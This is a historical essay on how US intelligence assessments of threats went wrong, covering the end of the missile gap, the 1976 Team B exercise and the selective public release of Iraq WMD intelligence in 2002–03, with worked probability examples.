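The correction reached Kennedy in stages. In early September 1961 General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, sent a paper for the president to Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* reported that the agencies' views of Soviet strength in mid-1961 ranged from "a few" to 125, and that the official figure of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". The new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers followed on 21 September. Four days later, drawing on another leak,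 Alsop, who had done as much as anyone to publicise the gap, told his readers that the Soviets had "well under 50" ICBMs and could not consider a surprise attack. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy was still trying to find out how the mistake had happened, and asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of it.

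## Choosing the assessors: Team B, 1976

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts read its secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write rival assessments, an exercise now known as Team B. Its most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that US intelligence agencies had failed to see this for years. The missile gap analysts had erred mainly because they had little evidence. By 1976 satellites had supplied a great deal, and Team B's errors came more from who read the evidence and the question they were given.

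### How the experiment came about

After the missile gap, the public tended to think that the intelligence agencies exaggerated Soviet strength. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, his defence of the exercise, recalls that in 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a leading specialist on nuclear weapons, accused the agencies of persistently underestimating the Soviet threat. Their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had indeed been too low. At about the time of Wohlstetter's criticism, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, giving critics another reason to doubt its work.

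The critics had an ally in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed intelligence for the White House. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Gerald Ford that outsiders compete with the agencies, using the same evidence. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, objected and offered an internal review of past estimates instead. But the board's executive secretary later said the review was "so condemnatory" of ten years of estimates that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, could not refuse the competition. Bush agreed to it in June 1976.

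Three outside panels studied, respectively, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defences, and Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the third panel, which Pipes led. "Team A" was simply the agencies working on their annual estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces. Howard Stoertz, who had conceded the errors of the missile gap in a 1968 talking paper, led it.

### A panel of pessimists

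Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states that the panel was made up of analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies' consensus. Their task was to decide "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated. If they decided it could, they also had to explain why the estimates were wrong.

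Nobody asked a panel to find out whether a good case could be made for a smaller threat. A good case is also a low standard, because ambiguous evidence may support good cases for several incompatible conclusions. Pipes says that before taking the job he asked CIA officials whether he should judge between competing views or argue for one, and that they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. The panel followed this instruction and agreed that its product would be a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976).

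The CIA gave Pipes a list of candidates, mostly officers and defence scientists. He chose two and proposed nine others, seven of whom the agency accepted. They included Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Pipes explains that he wanted people who understood Soviet politics as well as missiles, since he thought Soviet leaders never separated the two. That is a sensible reason to choose specialists on Soviet policy, but it does not justify choosing only those with a pessimistic view of the Soviet threat.

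The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that the panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. Pipes denies that the members reached their conclusions before they saw the evidence, and cites their work schedule. But according to the CIA minutes, the members agreed at their first meeting, on 18 August, that the official estimate rested on "unwarranted assumptions", including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Staff ordered the panel's library of documents after that meeting. Graham, at least, must have known earlier estimates well from his old job, so the panel had some knowledge to draw on. Still, the members had settled on what became their main criticism before they examined the new evidence together.

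A panel's composition matters even when its members are honest. Suppose a president thinks there is an even chance that the threat is worse than the official estimate. A balanced panel might report a worse threat 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 30 per cent of the time when there is not. Its report should raise the president's confidence from 50 per cent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent. A panel of known pessimists might report a worse threat 95 per cent of the time when there is one and 90 per cent when there is not, so its report should raise his confidence only to about 51 per cent. The president learns almost nothing from the pessimists' verdict, though he may learn something from their arguments if somebody else checks them.

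Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection in a separate statement attached to the Senate report. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had misled their readers, so it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with those estimates. A similar experiment in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for hiring hostile critics, but it is weaker as a defence of Team B, because the panel also wrote its own estimate of Soviet aims.

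Senator Malcolm Wallop went further and called for separate teams, each making the best possible case from the evidence. Such a contest can work if both sides have an advocate, but in 1976 only Team B was arguing for a side. The official estimate had to accommodate every agency, from Air Force intelligence, which was at least as alarmed as Team B, to the State Department, which was much less so. The committee thought the exercise had wrongly cast this whole range of opinion as "doves".

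### What Team B argued

Team B mainly accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks and wants what you would in its place. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side is safe because it could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither gains much by building more weapons than that requires. Team B argued that the agencies had attributed this outlook to Soviet leaders without evidence, and had also assumed that Moscow, like an American government, would rather spend less on arms and more on consumers.

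The panel blamed the agencies' reliance on "hard" data from satellites and listening posts. Such data can show that a country has built a missile but not what the missile is for. Analysts have to assume some purpose to make sense of the photographs, and if they never state that assumption, they will probably base it on their own values. Pipes later compared this to seeing someone buy a knife, where the meaning of the purchase depends on whether the buyer is a chef or the leader of a street gang. Team B was right about this, and its proposed remedy of openly stating assumptions about Soviet aims would have helped in the 1950s too.

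The panel looked for evidence of those aims in Russian history, Communist doctrine and Soviet military writing. Soviet officers followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as an extension of politics, and they wrote about how to win a nuclear war. Team B reasoned that a ruling party that gives orders through doctrine would confuse its own officials if it didn't mean what it said. The panel also noted that the Soviet Union had reinforced more than 700 military facilities against nuclear attack and was spending the equivalent of about a billion dollars a year on civil defence. It took these preparations as a sign that Soviet leaders did not consider nuclear war suicidal.

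A Soviet government that considered nuclear war suicidal might still have invested in civil defence to save what it could. According to Garthoff, the State Department's intelligence bureau took this view, calling Soviet civil defence a "prudent hedge". Military writing is also ambiguous evidence of what a government believes, because officers who plan for a war will write about winning it whether or not their government thinks it can.

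Team B's rules for reading the evidence made it hard for anything to count against its conclusion. It took aggressive statements to Soviet audiences as sincere, but assumed that milder ones made privately to Westerners were meant to influence foreign opinion. It conceded that Soviet leaders had usually been cautious and had backed down when a confrontation with the United States threatened. But it attributed this to military weakness and expected the caution to fade as Soviet strength grew. Treating both boldness and restraint as support for the same view of Soviet aims comes close to the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.

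Garthoff also rejects as "demonstrably untrue" the panel's claim that there was no evidence of Soviet leaders accepting mutual assured destruction or any of its corollaries. He gives a reason to doubt that mirror-imaging explained the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. The United States wanted only to deter an attack, yet it had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. Analysts who assumed the Soviets thought like Americans would have expected them to want about as many.

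### The Backfire bomber

Team B reasoned that if Soviet leaders wanted to win a nuclear war, they would presumably want weapons suited to winning one, and it interpreted uncertain evidence about Soviet weapons accordingly. The Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, was a good test of this approach because US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Moscow intended it for attacks on the United States or for targets in Europe, in China and at sea.

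Much of the dispute over the Backfire bomber was about how far it could fly and still return without refuelling. Most agencies put this radius at about 2,800 nautical miles, while a recent CIA study put it at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought the difference hardly mattered, because every Backfire that American intelligence had seen carried a probe for refuelling in flight. Even by the CIA's estimate, two refuellings would extend the radius to more than 3,000 nautical miles.

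The chapter fairly listed the evidence on the other side. The Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft, Backfire crews had practised refuelling very little, their observed missions were short, and they did not use the Arctic bases from which they could best reach America. Team B responded mostly with possibilities. It said that a Soviet transport plane might be turned into a tanker, and that the programme was young, so its real purpose might not show until more aircraft were in service. It also noted that the Soviets were building a smaller aircraft, the Fencer, which could already cover many targets in Western Europe.

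Team B also used a forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions. It expected the Soviets to have built "perhaps 500" Backfires by early 1984, and it said that so many Backfires and Fencers together would "appear excessive for the peripheral mission alone". In 1976 there were a little over twenty Backfires at two bases. The panel said it had good evidence of large-scale production and cited photographs of an expanding factory. Air Force analysts had once projected a fleet of Bisons in much the same way, from the floor space of a Moscow plant.

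The actual number of Backfire bombers by 1984 was 235, according to Garthoff, who adds that Team B considerably overestimated the plane's range. The Soviets trained Backfire crews and deployed the bombers for targets around their own borders, as the CIA had predicted.

The panel also fell into mirror-imaging. It noted that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber because American commanders planned to refuel it several times, even though its radius was shorter than the lowest estimate for the Backfire. Team B inferred that the Soviets could refuel the Backfire in the same way. With enough tankers and training they could have, but Team B was attributing an American practice to a country that had shown little sign of copying it.

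The list of main points at the front of the chapters includes the claim that the Backfire bomber "clearly possesses intercontinental capability" but omits the evidence about tankers, training and bases. Someone who read only the list would have missed how mixed the evidence was.

### Submarines and the system nobody found

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The official estimate for 1975 judged that the Soviets had little potential to solve this problem within ten years. Team B called this overconfident. Since the mid-1960s, the Soviets had invested heavily in detecting submarines by means other than sound, such as their magnetism or wakes, and American scientists did not fully understand some of these methods.

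This was a reasonable criticism of the estimate's certainty. Ten years is a long time in research, and Team B was right that the chance of a breakthrough was not zero. It also sensibly asked for a review by scientists with no stake in the answer.

But the panel also wrote, much more oddly, that given how much the Soviets had spent, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have some systems in service and would add others, and did not mention the simpler explanation that the research had not worked.

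Failing to find a weapon can never make it more likely that the weapon exists. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent belief that the Soviets have a secret detection system, and thinks American intelligence would miss such a system half the time. If there is no system, the searchers will find nothing. After an empty search, the chance that the system exists is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1),

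or about 11 per cent. If American intelligence had no chance at all of finding the system, the figure would stay at 20 per cent. It could not rise. Heavy Soviet spending might justify starting with a higher figure, but the empty search would still push it down or leave it where it was.

Team B went a step further than the Air Force analysts of the missile gap. Those analysts had said that a lack of evidence did not disprove large numbers of Soviet missiles, whereas Team B treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet non-acoustic anti-submarine system as a possible sign that the Soviets had succeeded in building one. Garthoff observes that the panel found the lack of information ominous rather than reassuring, but no such system ever appeared.

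At least one member handled missing evidence better in conversation. At a meeting on 8 September, the panel discussed whether the Soviets might fire missiles on unusually low paths to shorten warning time. According to the CIA minutes, Graham said the agencies could reasonably expect to detect tests of such a system. Wolfowitz, a young official from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that concealing important capabilities was part of Soviet philosophy. General Jasper Welch replied that Moscow had little to gain by hiding this one. The final report has ten papers on Soviet weapons and defences, and none is about low flight paths.

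### The other forecasts

Garthoff concludes that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. He compares several of them with what later became known.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| Finding submarines without sound | some systems might already be in use | no such threat appeared |
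| Mobile missiles | the Soviets could quickly turn medium-range SS-20s into ICBMs | they converted none, and never deployed the related SS-16 ICBM |
| Missile defence | mobile equipment could add a significant capability | they fielded no mobile system |
| Military spending | no restraint from the civilian economy, now or in the foreseeable future | growth had just slowed and stayed low for years |

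Some of Team B's claims were warnings about what Moscow could do, and such a warning can be sound even if the event never happens. The SS-20, for example, did share its first two stages with an intercontinental missile. But on Garthoff's account, the panel's corrections to the official estimate always made the threat larger, and this counts against it, because honest errors about bombers, submarines and budgets should not all fall on the same side. One belief about Soviet aims lay behind all these errors, so a panel misled by it on one weapon was likely to be misled on the next.

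That belief determined how Team B read the evidence, most clearly on spending. In 1976 the agencies learned that the Soviet military budget for 1970 had been twice as large as they had thought. Team B took this as proof that the Soviet armed forces had an almost absolute first claim on resources. But the agencies counted missiles and bombers separately, and the new budget figure did not change those counts. It could as easily have meant that Soviet weapons cost more than anyone had realised, and so were a heavier burden on a weak economy. In 1982 CIA analysts worked out that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1976, at most half the rate they had been reporting, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

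### The technical panels and the "window of vulnerability"

The other two panels had narrower questions and a better reception. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called their exchanges with the agencies constructive and "the most rewarding" part of the experiment, with real give-and-take. The CIA minutes of a joint meeting suggest why. Roland Herbst, of the missile accuracy panel, thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate allowed. But he said that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, and that there were no data on the quality of the guidance systems in the two most important new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. Members of the air defence panel said they had more data than they could evaluate in the time.

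Accuracy mattered because small differences had large effects. A missile in a concrete silo survives unless a warhead lands very close. If r is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo, and m is the distance within which half the warheads land, the chance that one working warhead destroys it is roughly

1 − 0.5^((r/m)²).

Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 metres of a missile silo to destroy the missile inside. If half the warheads land within 300 metres of their targets, each has a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance rises to 79 per cent if half land within 200 metres, and to 94 per cent if half land within 150 metres. With one warhead aimed at each of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles, about 500 missiles would survive in the first case, 210 in the second and 60 in the third. Analysts who misjudged Soviet accuracy by a hundred metres or so could therefore reach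 opposite conclusions about whether the Minuteman force was safe.

Estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were the source of the "window of vulnerability", the fear that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The accuracy panel's criticism of past estimates had some merit, since Garthoff agrees that the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. But Team B then overestimated the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19, and from 1977 to 1980 the agencies did too. Garthoff attributes the agencies' error to Soviet missile tests that went better than expected, not to Team B's arguments. In 1978 the agencies predicted that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981. By early 1984 they had revised their accuracy figures, and their next estimate moved the predicted date to the early 1990s.

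Even with accurate missiles, the Soviets would still have faced the remaining American submarines and bombers. The agencies pointed this out as early as their 1973 estimate, and a presidential commission under General Brent Scowcroft repeated it in 1983. Team B's chapter on submarines was only three pages long, but it mattered a great deal, because a surprise attack on the silos made little sense unless Moscow could also find the submarines.

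Soviet records later weakened the case further. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) to conclude that the Soviet build-up of the 1970s neither aimed at a successful first strike on American missiles nor gave Moscow the means for one.

### The leak and the next estimate

On 5 November the two sides met at CIA headquarters to criticise each other's drafts. Stoertz let his junior analysts speak first, and they faced generals, professors and former senior officials. By Pipes's account, a single question from Team B left the agencies' main speaker open-mouthed and unable to answer. The Senate committee later criticised the agencies for allowing such a mismatch. Skill in debate is a poor guide to how accurately a team can forecast the number of bombers a country will build.

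The experiment was supposed to be secret, but the *Boston Globe* described it on 20 October, before the panel had finished. On 26 December the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the outsiders had turned the official estimate around by "180 degrees". Jimmy Carter, who had promised arms control talks and a smaller defence budget, was about to take office as president. The Senate committee could not establish who had leaked the story.

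The public now knew Team B's conclusion but could not inspect its evidence. According to the CIA minutes, the panel's members had discussed on 2 December how to get the report published after a CIA official refused to declassify it. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit it. Pipes suggested writing articles on the same subject without secret information, and in July 1977 he published one called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". The report itself was still secret in 1986.

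Pipes and his critics disagree about how much the panel changed the estimate that Bush signed on 21 December. Pipes heard Team A present its revised findings on 2 December and thought they agreed with his own "in all essential points". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the claim of a 180-degree turn incorrect. The official responsible for the estimate also disputed Pipes's version in a letter to the magazine that published it. He wrote that the agencies had been growing more concerned for several years because the Soviet programmes continued, and that they had adopted some of the three panels' valid points but not their more extreme views.

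The texts support him more than they support Pipes. In 1975 the agencies had already raised the "elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted some form of nuclear superiority. In 1976 they wrote that Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them "more latitude" abroad. The military intelligence services dissented because they thought this was too mild. The State Department dissented because it thought Soviet leaders did not expect any improvement that would substantially change their behaviour. Garthoff finds that Team B made some of the CIA's language more cautious and encouraged the Air Force, but did not lead to significant changes.

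Team B had more influence outside the government. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group formed in 1976 to warn the public about Soviet strength. Pipes joined its executive committee early in 1977 and wrote two of its main statements. The group campaigned for higher defence spending and against SALT II, the arms control treaty that Carter was negotiating. Pipes writes that the controversy over Team B had created a "propitious atmosphere" for this work. In early 1978 Moynihan said that the panel's view of Soviet aims had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Ronald Reagan was a member of the committee, and he appointed nearly thirty other members to high posts in his first weeks as president.

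### Judging Team B

Senator Gary Hart, in a statement attached to the Senate report, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Anne Cahn's history, *Killing Detente* (1998), also treats it as part of a campaign by the American right against détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. Pipes answers that a factual claim is either correct or not, whatever the motives of the people who make it. He complains that hardly anyone asked whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. This is a fair complaint about the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which did not try to decide whose estimates were right. Wallop objected at the time that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without doing so.

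Pipes's best evidence is that the Soviet Union deployed eleven new strategic systems in the 1970s while the United States deployed one. Garthoff replies that the Americans had built up earlier. They added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviets added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. The United States then stopped adding missiles and put several warheads on many of the ones it had. In 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000. The Soviet build-up was large, but it was at least as consistent with trying to catch up as with planning to win a nuclear war.

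Garthoff admits that we cannot fully establish what Soviet leaders privately believed, though he has seen no evidence that they ever thought they could survive and win a nuclear war. Pipes wrote before the Soviet collapse and could not have known what came to light afterwards. But the State Department was offering less alarming explanations in the same estimate, so he could have known that these also fitted his panel's evidence.

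In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the nuclear weapons programmes of the Reagan years and found that the Defense Department had overstated the Soviet threat to American missile silos. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first defence secretary, defended worst-case analysis. He said that one should always use it in defence because the country could not afford to be wrong, and that if America had won the Cold War by too much, so be it. That argument may justify planning for a high estimate of the threat, but it does not justify telling Congress that the high estimate is the likely one.

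Ten years after the 1976 exercise, the agencies were consulting outsiders more often, as advisers rather than competitors, and choosing them from a wider range of opinion. The Senate committee had recommended much the same, with panels free of "narrow preconceptions, of whatever kind". The official who had run the 1976 estimate wrote at the time that estimates had improved, partly because they paid more attention to Soviet military doctrine, and he gave the three panels some of the credit. Team B's members had also made a good proposal, recorded in the CIA file, that every major estimate include a review of how earlier estimates on the subject had turned out, written by analysts who had not worked on them.

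## Selective release of secret evidence: Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In 1976 the public learned Team B's conclusion from a leak and could not inspect the evidence behind it. In 2002 and early 2003 the US government deliberately released secret intelligence about Iraq in a white paper, in speeches and before the United Nations Security Council. It also chose what to keep secret, and its audience could not tell what was missing.

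A selection of reports can mislead even if every report in it is genuine. Suppose an agency holds twelve independent reports on whether a country has a secret weapons programme. If there is a programme, each report has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to one. If there is none, each has a 30 per cent chance. An undecided citizen then hears three alarming reports. If these were the only reports, the chance of a programme would rise from 50 per cent to

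0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³),

or about 93 per cent. But a government that wants to make a case will release three alarming reports whenever it has three. With twelve to choose from, it would have at least three about 75 per cent of the time even if there were no programme, and almost always if there were one. Its announcement should therefore raise the chance only to 1 / (1 + 0.75), or about 57 per cent. The citizen cannot make this correction without knowing how many reports the agency holds.

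### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium for a bomb by spinning uranium gas very fast inside a tube called a rotor. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the argument over what the tubes were for. The order violated UN resolutions, which banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose.

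On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". It gave no detailed reasons, and the judgment was largely the work of one centrifuge analyst. The Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear laboratories, disagreed the next day, and by 9 May it had found a better explanation. Iraq had previously bought similar tubes to make the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. It had 160,000 of those tubes in 1989 and still had 66,737 in 1996.

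In July 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes' dimensions matched a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s. The Senate committee later listed the measurements.

| | Tubes Iraq ordered in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm |
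| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |

Only the tubes' inner diameter came close to that of Zippe's centrifuge rotors. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate included a chart that compared the tubes with centrifuge rotors but left out the rocket tubes. It also wrongly gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotors as 2.8 millimetres, although Department of Energy analysts had repeatedly pointed out the error. A separate box mentioned, though, that inspectors had once found tubes of "apparently similar dimensions" in Iraq.

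Iraq could have copied the rocket's measurements deliberately to disguise an order for rotors, but the tubes would have made very poor ones. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 centrifuges of this kind to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. It also said that nobody had ever run a production plant with rotors of this size and material. One of its analysts told the committee's staff that his first reaction had been that "we should just give them the tubes". To build 32,000 centrifuges from 64,000 tubes, Iraq would also have needed 64,000 end caps and as many bearings, and no report showed it looking for them.

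The CIA's best argument was that Iraq wanted the tubes made to unusually exact measurements. Engineers who worked on American rockets agreed that the specifications were stricter than a rocket needed, but said that inexperienced designers often ask for too much precision. The CIA also treated Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of a nuclear purpose, but Iraq used them even for everyday goods it could import legally. The CIA thought $17.50 a tube was suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for something similar.

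The Army's ground intelligence centre supported the CIA, saying the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, the Medusa, which used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, but the centre's analyst did not know the Medusa's specifications. He had not read the Energy Department's papers either.

Secrecy also limited debate between the two sides inside the government. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more assessments that mentioned the tubes. It sent most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified that he did not learn of the dispute until mid-September 2002. The dispute was by then almost a year and a half old. That month the CIA asked outside contractors for their opinion and gave them only its own material and the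 Army centre's. A day later the contractors delivered a report supporting the CIA's view.

### From the estimate to the white paper

Several senators asked for the NIE in September 2002 because Congress was about to debate a war and no such estimate on Iraq's weapons existed. The agencies approved it on 1 October. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the parts that the White House released in July 2003. In them, most agencies judged the tubes and some other purchases to be "compelling evidence" that Iraq was again trying to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's view that the tubes were probably for something else appears in brackets. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, explained at the end of the key judgments why it agreed with Energy.

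The phrase "most agencies" gave the majority view too much weight. The majority consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and two agencies that specialise in intercepted messages and satellite pictures. The four agencies that weighed all the evidence were evenly split over whether the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, was one of the two that doubted it.

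On the wider question of whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, the same four agencies split three to one, with only INR unconvinced. But the agencies in the majority relied on different evidence. The CIA depended heavily on the tubes. Energy rejected that evidence, and its reasons in July 2002 included a report that Iraq might be seeking uranium from Niger, which INR considered "highly dubious". A reader who trusted Energy about centrifuges and INR about Niger would have had mainly magnets, machine tools and meetings between Saddam Hussein and his scientists to go on, all of which had possible innocent explanations.

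The CIA released the public version on 4 October as *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). It said that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, "but some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs". A careful reader could learn from this that specialists disagreed, but not that the government's centrifuge experts held the minority view, or that INR doubted the whole case for a revived nuclear programme.

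Officials at the National Intelligence Council told the Senate committee that they kept disagreements between agencies out of public papers because Iraq might learn which cover story Americans would believe. That worry is reasonable in general, but Iraq had already told inspectors in 1996 that it used such aluminum tubes for rockets, so publishing the disagreement in the white paper would not have given it that explanation.

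Other judgments lost more on the way to the public.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" and could deliver them by several means | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", with the same means of delivery, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
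| Drones | "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent", but Air Force intelligence disagrees and thinks their small size suggests reconnaissance | "most analysts believe" they are probably for biological weapons, with no mention of the Air Force |

In the first row, the figure of a few hundred tons fits the classified range, which the body of the white paper gives in full, but the white paper omits the agencies' admission that they knew very little about the stockpile. In the second row, the white paper states an assessment as fact and adds a threat to American territory. The classified estimate did discuss attacks on the United States, but it said that Iraq would probably try them if it feared for the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. In the third row, the white paper omits a dissent from the agency with the most technical knowledge of drones.

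The white paper also described gaps in the intelligence differently. The classified estimate stated, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The body of the white paper said that such information was "yet to be uncovered" because of Iraqi concealment. This wording implied that there was something to find, which the estimate had left open.

The official in charge of the white paper told the Senate committee that he had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for reasons of style. He did not know which agency would be named as the author, so "we" might refer to nobody. That may well be true, but a 1998 white paper on the same subject had expressed uncertainty without "we", in phrases such as "Iraq could" and "the evidence strongly suggests". Style also does not explain the removal of the Air Force's dissent. The committee found that the changes misrepresented the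 agencies' judgments to the public.

The classified text also presented a judgment as fact. Its second sentence stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", without "we judge". Two CIA analysts later told the committee that the sentence should have included that qualification. The white paper copied the sentence word for word.

### Why critics could not answer

Officials had started talking about the tubes before the estimate existed. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported the CIA's view of them, citing administration officials. On television that day Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". In another interview, Vice President Dick Cheney pointed to the newspaper's story as public confirmation. The Energy Department's rocket explanation, by then sixteen months old, was still secret.

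Five days later the same newspaper reported that the agencies disagreed. An administration official told the paper that the best technical experts, at laboratories like Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Energy officials, including the head of intelligence at Oak Ridge, told the Senate committee that the vast majority of the laboratories' experts disagreed with the CIA. Those experts could not publicly correct the official because their analysis was classified. Outside physicists could doubt the CIA's claim, but they could not publish a comparison of the tubes' measurements with the rocket's.

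Members of Congress could read the classified estimate but could not quote it. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, had seen it and so knew what to ask for. At his request, Tenet declassified a few passages on 7 October, including the judgment that Iraq seemed to be "drawing a line short of conducting terrorist attacks" against the United States. The white paper had left that judgment out. The official responsible for the nuclear section said that publishing such judgments would tell Saddam what the agencies thought he was thinking. Congress voted to authorise the war later that week.

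The government kept releasing only the parts of the estimate that suited it. According to a prosecutor's 2006 court filing, Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, testified that President Bush had authorised him to disclose parts of it to a reporter in July 2003, days before the White House published excerpts. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, asked for the whole estimate, the CIA sent it 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text.

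### Niger and Curveball

The claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Niger began with reports from a foreign intelligence service. The NIE mentioned them on page 24 and said that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake", a refined form of uranium. It added that the agencies could not confirm whether Iraq had obtained any. INR's objection was on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. The Senate committee found that the objection had ended up there by accident, partly because the agencies had written the estimate in a hurry.

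In October 2002 the United States obtained documents that supposedly recorded the deal. An INR analyst warned other agencies about problems with them, but the CIA and the DIA did not examine them closely enough to notice they were obvious forgeries. That same month Tenet had a reference to African uranium removed from a speech by Bush. In January 2003 Bush used a similar claim in his State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government. The CIA had approved the speech, but Tenet had not read it.

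The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The CIA privately accepted this within days. In June it concluded in a memorandum to Tenet that, without the documents, there was too little evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, a claim the president had made on national television. The CIA did not send the memorandum to anyone outside the agency.

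"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who had defected to Germany. He said he had helped build mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and his interviews produced 95 intelligence reports. The Germans questioned him themselves, and only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department specialist working with the CIA, met him before the war. The specialist found him badly hungover. In 2011 Curveball admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

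In December 2000, while Bill Clinton was still president and well before anyone was campaigning for a war, the agencies raised their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons because of new information, most importantly his. They noted that the claim about mobile plants came from a single source and that they had not confirmed it. The key judgments of October 2002 stated, without these caveats, that "Baghdad has mobile facilities".

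A commission that Bush appointed in 2004, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, later examined the case. It called the DIA's failure even to try to check Curveball's story "a major failure in operational tradecraft", in the findings that Drumheller and Monaghan reproduce. It also found that analysts had discounted early warnings about his behaviour.

### Powell at the Security Council

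On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, using satellite photographs and recordings of intercepted conversations. He had spent days at the CIA reviewing the text and wanted only solid intelligence in it. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, listed 38 claims in an early draft as weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's team removed or changed 28 of them, but several bad claims remained in the final speech.

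Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, which Rice had not mentioned. But he said the tubes' precision far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. INR had objected to this claim two days earlier because the tolerances were similar to those of an American rocket. Powell also said "we know from sources" that an Iraqi brigade was hiding missiles with biological warheads among palm trees, but the agencies could show the Senate committee only one source for this.

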